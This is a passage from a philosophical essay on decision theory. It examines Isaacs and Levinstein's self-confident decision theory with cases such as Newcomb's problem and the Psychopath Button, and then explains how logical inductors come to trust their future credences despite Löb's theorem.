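This weakens an argument that Isaacs and Levinstein base on a robot called Hal. Hal's designer can't make it certain of its own credences, but can choose how it acts on them. Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that a designer who wants Hal to make the best possible decisions should make it self-confident. But the designer will evaluate this plan by her own credences. If her credences match the low row, and Hal will be offered the 60-cent rain ticket, she should expect the standard version of Hal to do better. She has reason to make Hal self-confident if she trusts its credences conditional on its own decision situation, and Good's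 theorem doesn't show that she should.

Isaacs and Levinstein also appeal to accuracy. On any standard measure, an agent must expect conditionalising on true information to leave her credences at least as accurate as before. But Schwarz points out in a blog post that, on popular measures, conditionalising on a truth can actually make credences less accurate. Suppose a detective has credence 0.4 that the butler is guilty and 0.1 for each of six other suspects. The cook, one of the six, did it. If the detective conditionalises on the truth that it was the butler or the cook, his credences become 0.8 for the butler and 0.2 for the cook. The total squared error over the seven suspects rises from 1.02 to 1.28.

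Good's theorem also assumes that her choice of act has no bearing on which decision situation is actual. Decision theorists disagree about what to do when a choice is evidence about something it can't affect. Causal decision theory values an act by the good outcomes it is likely to bring about, while evidential decision theory values it by the good outcomes it indicates. In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she foresaw that you would take it alone, and nothing if she foresaw that you would take both. Evidential theory recommends taking only the closed box, and causal theory recommends taking both.

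Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will show the agent what is in the closed box unless she pays them $1. An evidential decision theorist knows that if she sees the contents, she will take both boxes whatever they are, and that the predictor will probably have foreseen this and left the closed box empty. So she pays not to look, and free information has a negative value for her, contrary to Good's theorem.

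Isaacs and Levinstein reply that if a theory prefers less informed credences, the theory is at fault. They support this in their paper on evidential theory with the case of John, a prisoner whose captors will torture him if a fair coin has landed tails. In each of two rounds, a light flashes red to indicate tails or green to indicate heads, and it is correct 90 per cent of the time. When John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later flash is also red. His captors then erase his memory. He is certain that he makes the same choice whenever he sees red.

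If John doesn't pay, a red flash gives him credence 0.9 that they will torture him. If he does pay, the flash he is looking at might be one he has already rigged, so it is weaker evidence of torture and his credence is lower. Evidential theory therefore recommends paying, though the dollar does nothing to prevent the torture. The calculation depends on a disputed view about how to update when one doesn't know what time it is, but on that view paying looks like a clear mistake. This counts against evidential theory, however, and Isaacs and Levinstein say the same about causal theory. Some philosophers think causal decision theorists will also sometimes pay to avoid information, but John's case gives no reason to think they would be mistaken to do so.

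### Betting one's life for a nickel

The most obvious objection to self-confident theory is that an agent can't use it to guide her choices. The philosopher Frank Jackson argued that a guide to action must in some sense be "present to the agent's mind", but Jane's conditional credences are not present to hers.

Suppose her credence in rain is 0.6, and someone offers her a nickel to bet her life that her credence in rain is 0.6. She has credence 0.5 that it is instead 0.4, in which case she would lose the bet and die. Self-confident theory requires her to accept. Isaacs and Levinstein admit that an agent who accepts will probably expect to die and won't understand why she is accepting. But she will survive, because the theory would have required her to refuse if her credence in rain were 0.4.

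They also argue that standard theory fails Jackson's test. Someone may be confident that it will rain but have no idea how confident she is. If she is offered a bet on rain at even odds, standard theory tells her to take it, but she can't tell that it does. An agent may also be wrong about what she can do. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a man who bends down to pick up $100 from the pavement. His back gives out, and he spends three days in hospital without the money. Standard theory tells him to take the best option he can actually carry out, so its advice depends on a fact about his back that he doesn't know. He also can't hedge, because reaching part of the way down wouldn't get him part of the money.

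This reply shows that no theory always gives advice its followers can recognise. But self-confident theory departs further from the agent's own point of view. The person who bets on rain at even odds is acting on her confidence that it will rain, even if she can't say exactly how confident she is, whereas Jane, in accepting the nickel, stakes her life on something she thinks is no more likely to be true than false.

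Whether she would expect to die depends on what she knows about herself. If she knows that she always follows self-confident theory, she can infer from her acceptance that her credence is 0.6 and that she is safe. Zollman and Dorst similarly say in a footnote that once the coin agent has learned her credences from the prices she posts, she will act as self-confident theory prescribes.

The theory still makes a difference before she learns this. The earlier bet wins $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Under standard theory she always accepts it, so she learns nothing from it. Under self-confident theory she refuses it after tails, which saves her $1 and tells her how the coin landed.

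However, the noise between credence and action that keeps an agent's credences opaque to her also makes the nickel bet dangerous. Suppose there is a small chance that Jane will act as though her credence were 0.6 when it is 0.4. If she values her life at $5 million, being disposed to take the nickel is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 1 in 100 million. Under standard theory, the bet looks terrible to her in both decision situations, so a little noise will hardly ever make her accept it. Self-confident theory is therefore safest for an agent whose actions respond precisely to her credences. But such an agent will soon find out what her credences are, unless something else prevents her from learning from her actions.

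### Credences that bets do not reveal

Constructivists, who think credences only summarise preferences, have a different objection, which is that self-confident Jane isn't opaque after all. On the usual account, someone who will bet on a claim at any odds is certain of it. Jane will bet at any odds that her credence in rain is 0.6, so on this account she is certain that it is 0.6.

Zollman and Dorst's reply about the agent who always divides her credences by their sum before acting supports the same conclusion. A self-confident agent uses her conditional credences every time she acts, so we might say those are her real credences.

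Isaacs and Levinstein answer that this objection assumes the standard link between credences and preferences, which their theory rejects. To show what could replace that link, they prove a representation theorem, which gives conditions under which we can describe an agent's attitudes by a credence function and a utility function. It extends James Joyce's theorem for evidential decision theory. Joyce starts with two rankings of claims, one by how much the agent wants them to be true and the other by how likely she thinks they are.

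Isaacs and Levinstein give the agent both a likelihood ranking and a preference ranking at each world. The likelihood ranking must meet the usual conditions for matching a unique probability function, and it must treat her actual decision situation as possible. It may also treat other decision situations as possible, but the preference ranking must ignore them. If a claim X is incompatible with her actual decision situation, she must find "X or Y" exactly as desirable as Y, for any Y incompatible with X. The two rankings have to fit together only after the likelihood ranking is conditioned on her actual decision situation.

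Given these conditions and some technical ones, each world has exactly one probability function that matches her likelihood ranking. Once we fix a scale, it also has exactly one utility function for which her preferences match expected utility conditional on her decision situation. The proof is short because Joyce's theorem applies unchanged once everything is conditional on the actual decision situation.

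So Jane can consistently bet at any odds that her credence is 0.6 while thinking this no more likely than not. But her likelihood ranking alone determines how confident she is that her credence is 0.6, and none of her bets reveals that confidence. Someone who follows Ramsey in identifying credences with dispositions to act may doubt that she has any such confidence. Isaacs and Levinstein can reply that Joyce had a separate reason for using a likelihood ranking, namely that in standard evidential theory an agent's preferences can be compatible with more than one credence function.

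Realists think a credence is a state that helps to cause choices, so they can accept that bets don't reveal every credence. Isaacs and Levinstein lean towards realism and think it is a good model of at least some artificial agents. For example, a system trained by reinforcement learning may store explicit numbers for the reward it expects and the probability that it will take a particular action.

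Even constructivists should agree that an agent can be wrong about which acts are available. Suppose a diner is nearly certain that the kitchen has run out of lobster, but it hasn't. If the only choices are chicken and fish, the chicken is better. If there is lobster too, the fish is probably fresh and is the best choice. Under standard theory, she should order the chicken. Under self-confident theory, she should order the fish, because she could in fact order lobster.

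### Why not condition on every truth?

If Jane does better by ignoring decision situations she isn't in, she might do better still by ignoring every other false possibility. Isaacs and Levinstein imagine a "height-confident" agent, who acts as though she were certain of her actual height, and an "actuality-confident" agent, who acts as though she were certain of every truth. Good's theorem applies to facts about an agent's height just as it does to facts about her credences, so we can't use it to explain why she should act as though she were certain only of her decision situation.

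Isaacs and Levinstein stop there because self-confident theory needs only the agent's credences, utilities and available acts, all of which standard theory already uses. A height-confident theory would also need her height. If someone could build a machine whose actions depended on its height, they think it might be a good idea to make it height-confident.

The unmarked clock shows how much this allows. Each position of the hand gives the agent a different row, so when she acts on her credences conditional on her decision situation, she is in effect acting on the hand's exact position, even though her glimpse narrowed it down only to three positions. She can do this only if whatever produces her actions distinguishes all twelve rows. If her actions don't distinguish the positions any better than her eyesight does, she can't follow the theory, and we might also doubt that she has twelve different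 sets of credences.

### Reasoning by cases

Isaacs and Levinstein argue that self-confident theory is sometimes easier to follow than standard theory, even though it uses facts the agent doesn't know. By following a theory, they mean doing what it prescribes, for whatever reason.

Their main example is the Psychopath Button, which Andy Egan introduced in 2007. Paul can press a button that would kill all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be better without them, and he is fairly confident that he isn't one. But he is also confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live alongside psychopaths than die.

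In Isaacs and Levinstein's version, Paul is also unsure of his own utilities. Suppose he has credence 0.1 that he would prefer to kill all the psychopaths, provided he isn't one. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.9 given that he has this preference and 0 given that he doesn't, so his overall credence is 0.09. Suppose also that he does have the preference, and that pressing the button is worth 10 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −50 if he is.

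Under causal decision theory, he should use his overall credence, because pressing the button can't make him a psychopath. The expected utility of pressing it is 0.91 × 10 − 0.09 × 50 = 4.6, and the expected utility of leaving it alone is zero, so he should press it. But he can't work this out, because he doesn't know that he has the preference. If he didn't have it, then under causal decision theory he should leave the button alone.

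Self-confident causal theory uses his credences conditional on his actual utilities, so the expected utility of pressing the button is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 50 = −44, and he should not press it. He can work this out without knowing his utilities. If he would prefer to kill the psychopaths, he is probably one himself, so he shouldn't press the button. If he would prefer to let them live, he shouldn't press it either.

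Isaacs and Levinstein construct a similar example for evidential theory. Susan would like to smoke, and she thinks that smoking is correlated with lung cancer only because a hidden condition causes both. Someone offers her a Camel cigarette. She doesn't know whether she prefers Camels or Marlboros, or which preference she considers evidence of the condition. In fact she prefers Camels and thinks that people who do are more likely to have the condition. Accepting the cigarette would be evidence that she prefers Camels, so under evidential theory she should refuse it, though she can't tell that she should. Self-confident evidential theory evaluates her options given her actual preference, so accepting the cigarette would be no further evidence that she has the condition. This is true whichever brand she prefers, so she can conclude that she should smoke.

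The right answer to both problems is controversial. Arif Ahmed has argued that pressing the button isn't always irrational. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that if the answer depends on the details, causal theory is still wrong, because it always recommends pressing. Paul's reasoning also depends on taking his preference as strong evidence that he is a psychopath. If his credence that he is a psychopath given the preference were below 1/6, self-confident theory would recommend pressing the button if he had the preference and not pressing it if he didn't. He could then follow it no better than he can follow standard causal theory. Jane is in the same position with her two tickets, because she should buy one if her credence in rain is high and the other if it is low.

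## How a computable reasoner can come to trust its future expectations

Every agent discussed so far has been certain of all mathematical truths. The rules of probability give each necessary truth a credence of 1, so if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, an agent with probabilistic credences is already sure of it. A real person or computer program would have to calculate the digit. Until then, it doesn't know what it will believe afterwards, even if it knows exactly what it thinks now and how it will do the calculation, because its later credence is the output of a computation it hasn't had time to run.

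Such a reasoner is also easy to Dutch-book. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) credit Ellery Eells with the point that, on the classic definition, a bookie needs only to know a logical fact that the agent doesn't. Suppose the digit is a 7, but her credence that it is a 7 is 0.1. The bookie buys a ticket from her for 10 cents that pays $1 if the digit is a 7, and she loses 90 cents in every possible world. Zollman and Dorst would call this unfair, because the bookie has solved a computing problem that she can't. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly limit the bookie's computing time in their definition.

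### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

"Logical Induction" describes a reasoner that posts a price between $0 and $1 every day for each sentence of a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, and its price is the reasoner's credence in the sentence. Some sentences are about the outputs of computer programs. Since the reasoner is itself a program, some are about its own prices. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences.

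A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares at the posted prices. Its trades may depend on all the prices up to and including today's. A trader is efficient if its computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. On any day, the trader's holdings have one possible value for each way of labelling the sentences true or false that fits the list of sentences proved so far. The trader exploits the prices if these values have no upper limit over time but never fall below some fixed floor. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader exploits.

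For example, suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover proves the sentence on day 10, the trader has risked $4.50 by the end of day 9. From day 10 on, the trader gains a certain 50 cents on each new share, and it can keep buying forever.

This standard is more lenient than immunity to Dutch books in that a logical inductor may lose any finite amount. It could price "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents for a thousand days, as long as it eventually stopped. The standard is also stricter, because a trader can exploit the prices without the guaranteed profit that a Dutch book requires. The trader only needs its possible gains to grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited.

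Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one. Each day the algorithm computes how a growing mixture of efficient traders would respond to any prices it might post, then posts prices at which the mixture can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, so it never gains more than a dollar in total. Every efficient trader eventually joins the mixture, with a small weight and a limited budget, so if any trader could exploit the prices, the mixture could too. The researchers designed the algorithm only to be computable and hard to exploit, and its trust in its later beliefs follows from those properties.

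### Today's expectation of tomorrow's

A logical inductor becomes nearly certain of its own current credences, to within a margin that shrinks over time. Its uncertainty about its later credences therefore does not come from poor introspection.

Let n be today and f(n) some later day, such as n + 1 or 2ⁿ. The rule f has to be simple enough for a trader to recognise the day when it arrives. Let Xₙ be a quantity between 0 and 1 that the reasoner can describe quickly, even if calculating its value would take centuries. If Eₙ is the reasoner's expectation on day n, the first theorem is:

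Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ(E_f(n)(Xₙ))

The sign ≈ means that the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. Now let Xₙ be 1 if a sentence φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The reasoner's expectation of Xₙ is then approximately its credence in φₙ, written Pₙ(φₙ), and we get a result called No Expected Net Update:

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ(P_f(n)(φₙ))

Let φₙ be the claim that the 10ⁿth digit of π is a 7. Suppose the reasoner has no efficient way to predict this digit but will have calculated it by day f(n). Its credence in φₙ today is about 0.1. It expects its credence on day f(n) to be about 1 with probability 0.1 and about 0 otherwise, so its expected later credence is also about 0.1. The coin agent violates the condition that these two match, because she expects her credence in heads to rise.

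To see roughly why the condition holds, suppose the reasoner keeps setting a price of 40 cents for φₙ and 50 cents for a contract that pays whatever φₙ costs on day f(n). A trader can buy φₙ, sell the contract and keep the 10-cent difference. On day f(n), it sells φₙ for exactly what it owes on the contract. The trader can repeat this forever at bounded risk by limiting how many of these trades it has open at once.

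A reasoner could satisfy this condition and still have no reason to trust itself. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, imagine one with credence 0.5 in φ that is certain it will later calculate whether φ is true and then react insanely, dropping its credence to 0 if φ is true and raising it to 1 if φ is false. Its expected later credence is 0.5, the same as its current credence, but its actual later credence is certain to be wrong. The unmarked clock was a milder case of the same problem.

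A stronger theorem rules this out by comparing the two expectations only on selected occasions. Let w be a weight between 0 and 1 that depends continuously on the reasoner's prices up to day f(n). Then:

Eₙ(Xₙ × w) ≈ Eₙ(E_f(n)(Xₙ) × w)

In the insane case, let w be 1 if the later credence is 1, and 0 if it is 0. The left-hand side is 0, because φ is false whenever w is 1. The right-hand side is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so a logical inductor can't keep expecting to react like this.

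The theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call Self-Trust follows almost immediately. Let w be 0 if the later credence in φₙ is p or less, and let it rise from 0 to 1 as that credence rises above p. Whenever w is positive, the later credence is above p, so the later credence multiplied by w is always at least p × w. Therefore:

Eₙ(Xₙ × w) ≳ p × Eₙ(w)

Here ≳ means that the left side can be smaller than the right only by an amount that shrinks to zero. If we divide both sides by Eₙ(w), the result is roughly that today's credence in φₙ, given that the later credence will be above p, is at least p. For example, a reasoner that now doubts a conjecture will still give it a credence of about 0.95 or more, conditional on later being over 95 per cent confident in it.

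### Why the threshold is continuous

Letting w jump from 0 to 1 as soon as the later credence passed p would be simpler, but it would make the theorem false. A technique of Kurt Gödel's lets us construct a sentence that is true if and only if the reasoner's credence in it on day f(n) is below 0.5. If the reasoner supposes that this credence will be 0.5 or higher, then the sentence is false on that supposition, and the reasoner's current credence in it, given the supposition, should be 0. This is reasonable because supposing something exact about its later credence gives the reasoner information that its later self can't use in the same way.

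On the day itself, the price of this sentence must be very close to 50 cents. If it were clearly lower, the sentence would be true and traders would buy, and if it were clearly higher, they would sell. If traders could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at 50 or above, there would be no price at which trading stopped. The definition therefore requires a trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices, so each trader neither buys nor sells at some price in between. The price comes so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on.

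The weight w is continuous for the same reason. For a later credence c and a small positive number δ, w is 0 when c is at most p, (c − p)/δ when c is between p and p + δ, and 1 when c is above p + δ. For example, let p be 0.5 and δ be 0.01, and suppose the later credence in the paradoxical sentence is equally likely to be 0.4999 or 0.5001. The sentence is true only in the first case, where w is 0, so the left-hand side of the Self-Trust inequality is 0. If w jumped from 0 to 1 at p, the right-hand side would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With the continuous weight, w is only 0.01 at a credence of 0.5001, so the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0025. This gap disappears as the later credence gets closer to 0.5.

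### How close this comes to total trust

Garrabrant and colleagues wrote five years before philosophers formulated total trust, so they don't make the following comparison. Levinstein and Spencer (2024) apply total trust to objective chance: given that a quantity's expectation according to the chances is at least x, any rational initial expectation of it should also be at least x. Self-Trust is the same principle for claims, with the reasoner's own credences on day f(n) in place of the chances, except that its threshold is blurred and it allows a vanishing error. The theorem about weights gives a version for quantities between 0 and 1.

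The blurring matters because the paradoxical sentence violates total trust for anyone who thinks her later credence in it might be 0.5 or higher. The coin agent avoids this violation because no claim about how the coin lands is true in exactly the worlds where her later credence in it is below 0.5. A reasoner that can describe its own program can't avoid such sentences.

It also affects which decisions the reasoner should postpone. Suppose that on day f(n) someone will offer it a $1 ticket on φₙ at price p. If it will buy a fraction w of the ticket, then by Self-Trust it now expects to lose at most an amount that tends to zero as n grows by waiting. But if it will buy the whole ticket as soon as its credence reaches p, waiting can be a mistake. For example, it would pay 50 cents for a ticket on the paradoxical sentence only when the ticket was worthless. Zollman and Dorst's noise between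 credence and action would help, because it would make the probability of buying rise gradually with the credence.

The vanishing error matters most when the reasoner thinks its later credence is unlikely to be above p. Suppose Eₙ(w) is 0.001 and today's error is also 0.001. The left-hand side of the inequality could then be 0, so the theorem would put no lower limit on the reasoner's credence today in φₙ given that its later credence will be above p.

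### Proof systems that cannot endorse their own proofs

Systems that reason only by proof can't have even this much trust in themselves. Such a system trusts itself about φ if it can prove "if I prove φ, then φ is true". *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that, by Löb's theorem, a system that trusts itself about φ can already prove φ. When φ is a contradiction, this gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent system of sufficient strength can prove its own consistency.

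The proof of Löb's theorem uses a variant of the paradoxical sentence. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "if the system proves L, then φ is true". If the system proves L, it can also prove that it does so, and can then derive φ. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove that if it proves L, it proves φ. If it also trusts itself about φ, it can conclude that if it proves L, φ is true. This conclusion is equivalent to L, so the system has proved L, and φ follows.

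A logical inductor avoids this result because it trusts its later credences only approximately and only through a blurred threshold. It also learns to trust its theorem prover, within limits. Suppose the prover uses the standard axioms of arithmetic and these are consistent. For any computable function g, however fast it grows, the inductor's credence on day n that the axioms give no proof of a contradiction in g(n) symbols or fewer approaches 1 as n grows. Its credence that the axioms are consistent converges to a number below 1, because the axioms can't prove their own consistency.

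*Formalizing the presumption of independence* discusses a reasoner that estimates quantities from arguments that fall short of proof. To trust itself, it would have to revise its estimate on learning that a good argument exists, even without seeing the argument. The paper describes this as plausible, since Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply, but investigating it properly would require a clearer idea of how such a reasoner would work.

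### No guarantee for a particular day

The self-trust theorems concern infinite sequences of sentences and guarantee only that the errors approach zero in the limit, so they guarantee nothing about a particular sentence on a particular day. A logical inductor could post absurd prices for its first million days, because traders could win only a finite amount from it in that time.

No program can calculate in general how long to wait, either. Suppose a program could name, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the reasoner's credence would stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence was provable. We could then find out whether any sentence was provable by running the theorem prover and the reasoner side by side. If it was provable, the prover would eventually prove it. If not, the credence would settle below 1, and we would eventually find it outside some margin after the day named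 for that margin. But no program can decide for every sentence of arithmetic whether it is provable, so no program can name these days.

The theorems are also about beliefs, not choices. Garrabrant and colleagues don't offer their algorithm as a practical tool, and it doesn't choose acts or even decide which questions to think about next. If an agent that runs a fixed program used the algorithm to compare its options, it would have to consider what would happen if the program chose an act that it won't in fact choose. Once the theorem prover has shown that the program won't choose that act, the reasoner's credence that it will goes to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that credences conditional on a disproved claim are reasonable, and an expected-utility maximiser would need those credences to work out what she was giving up.
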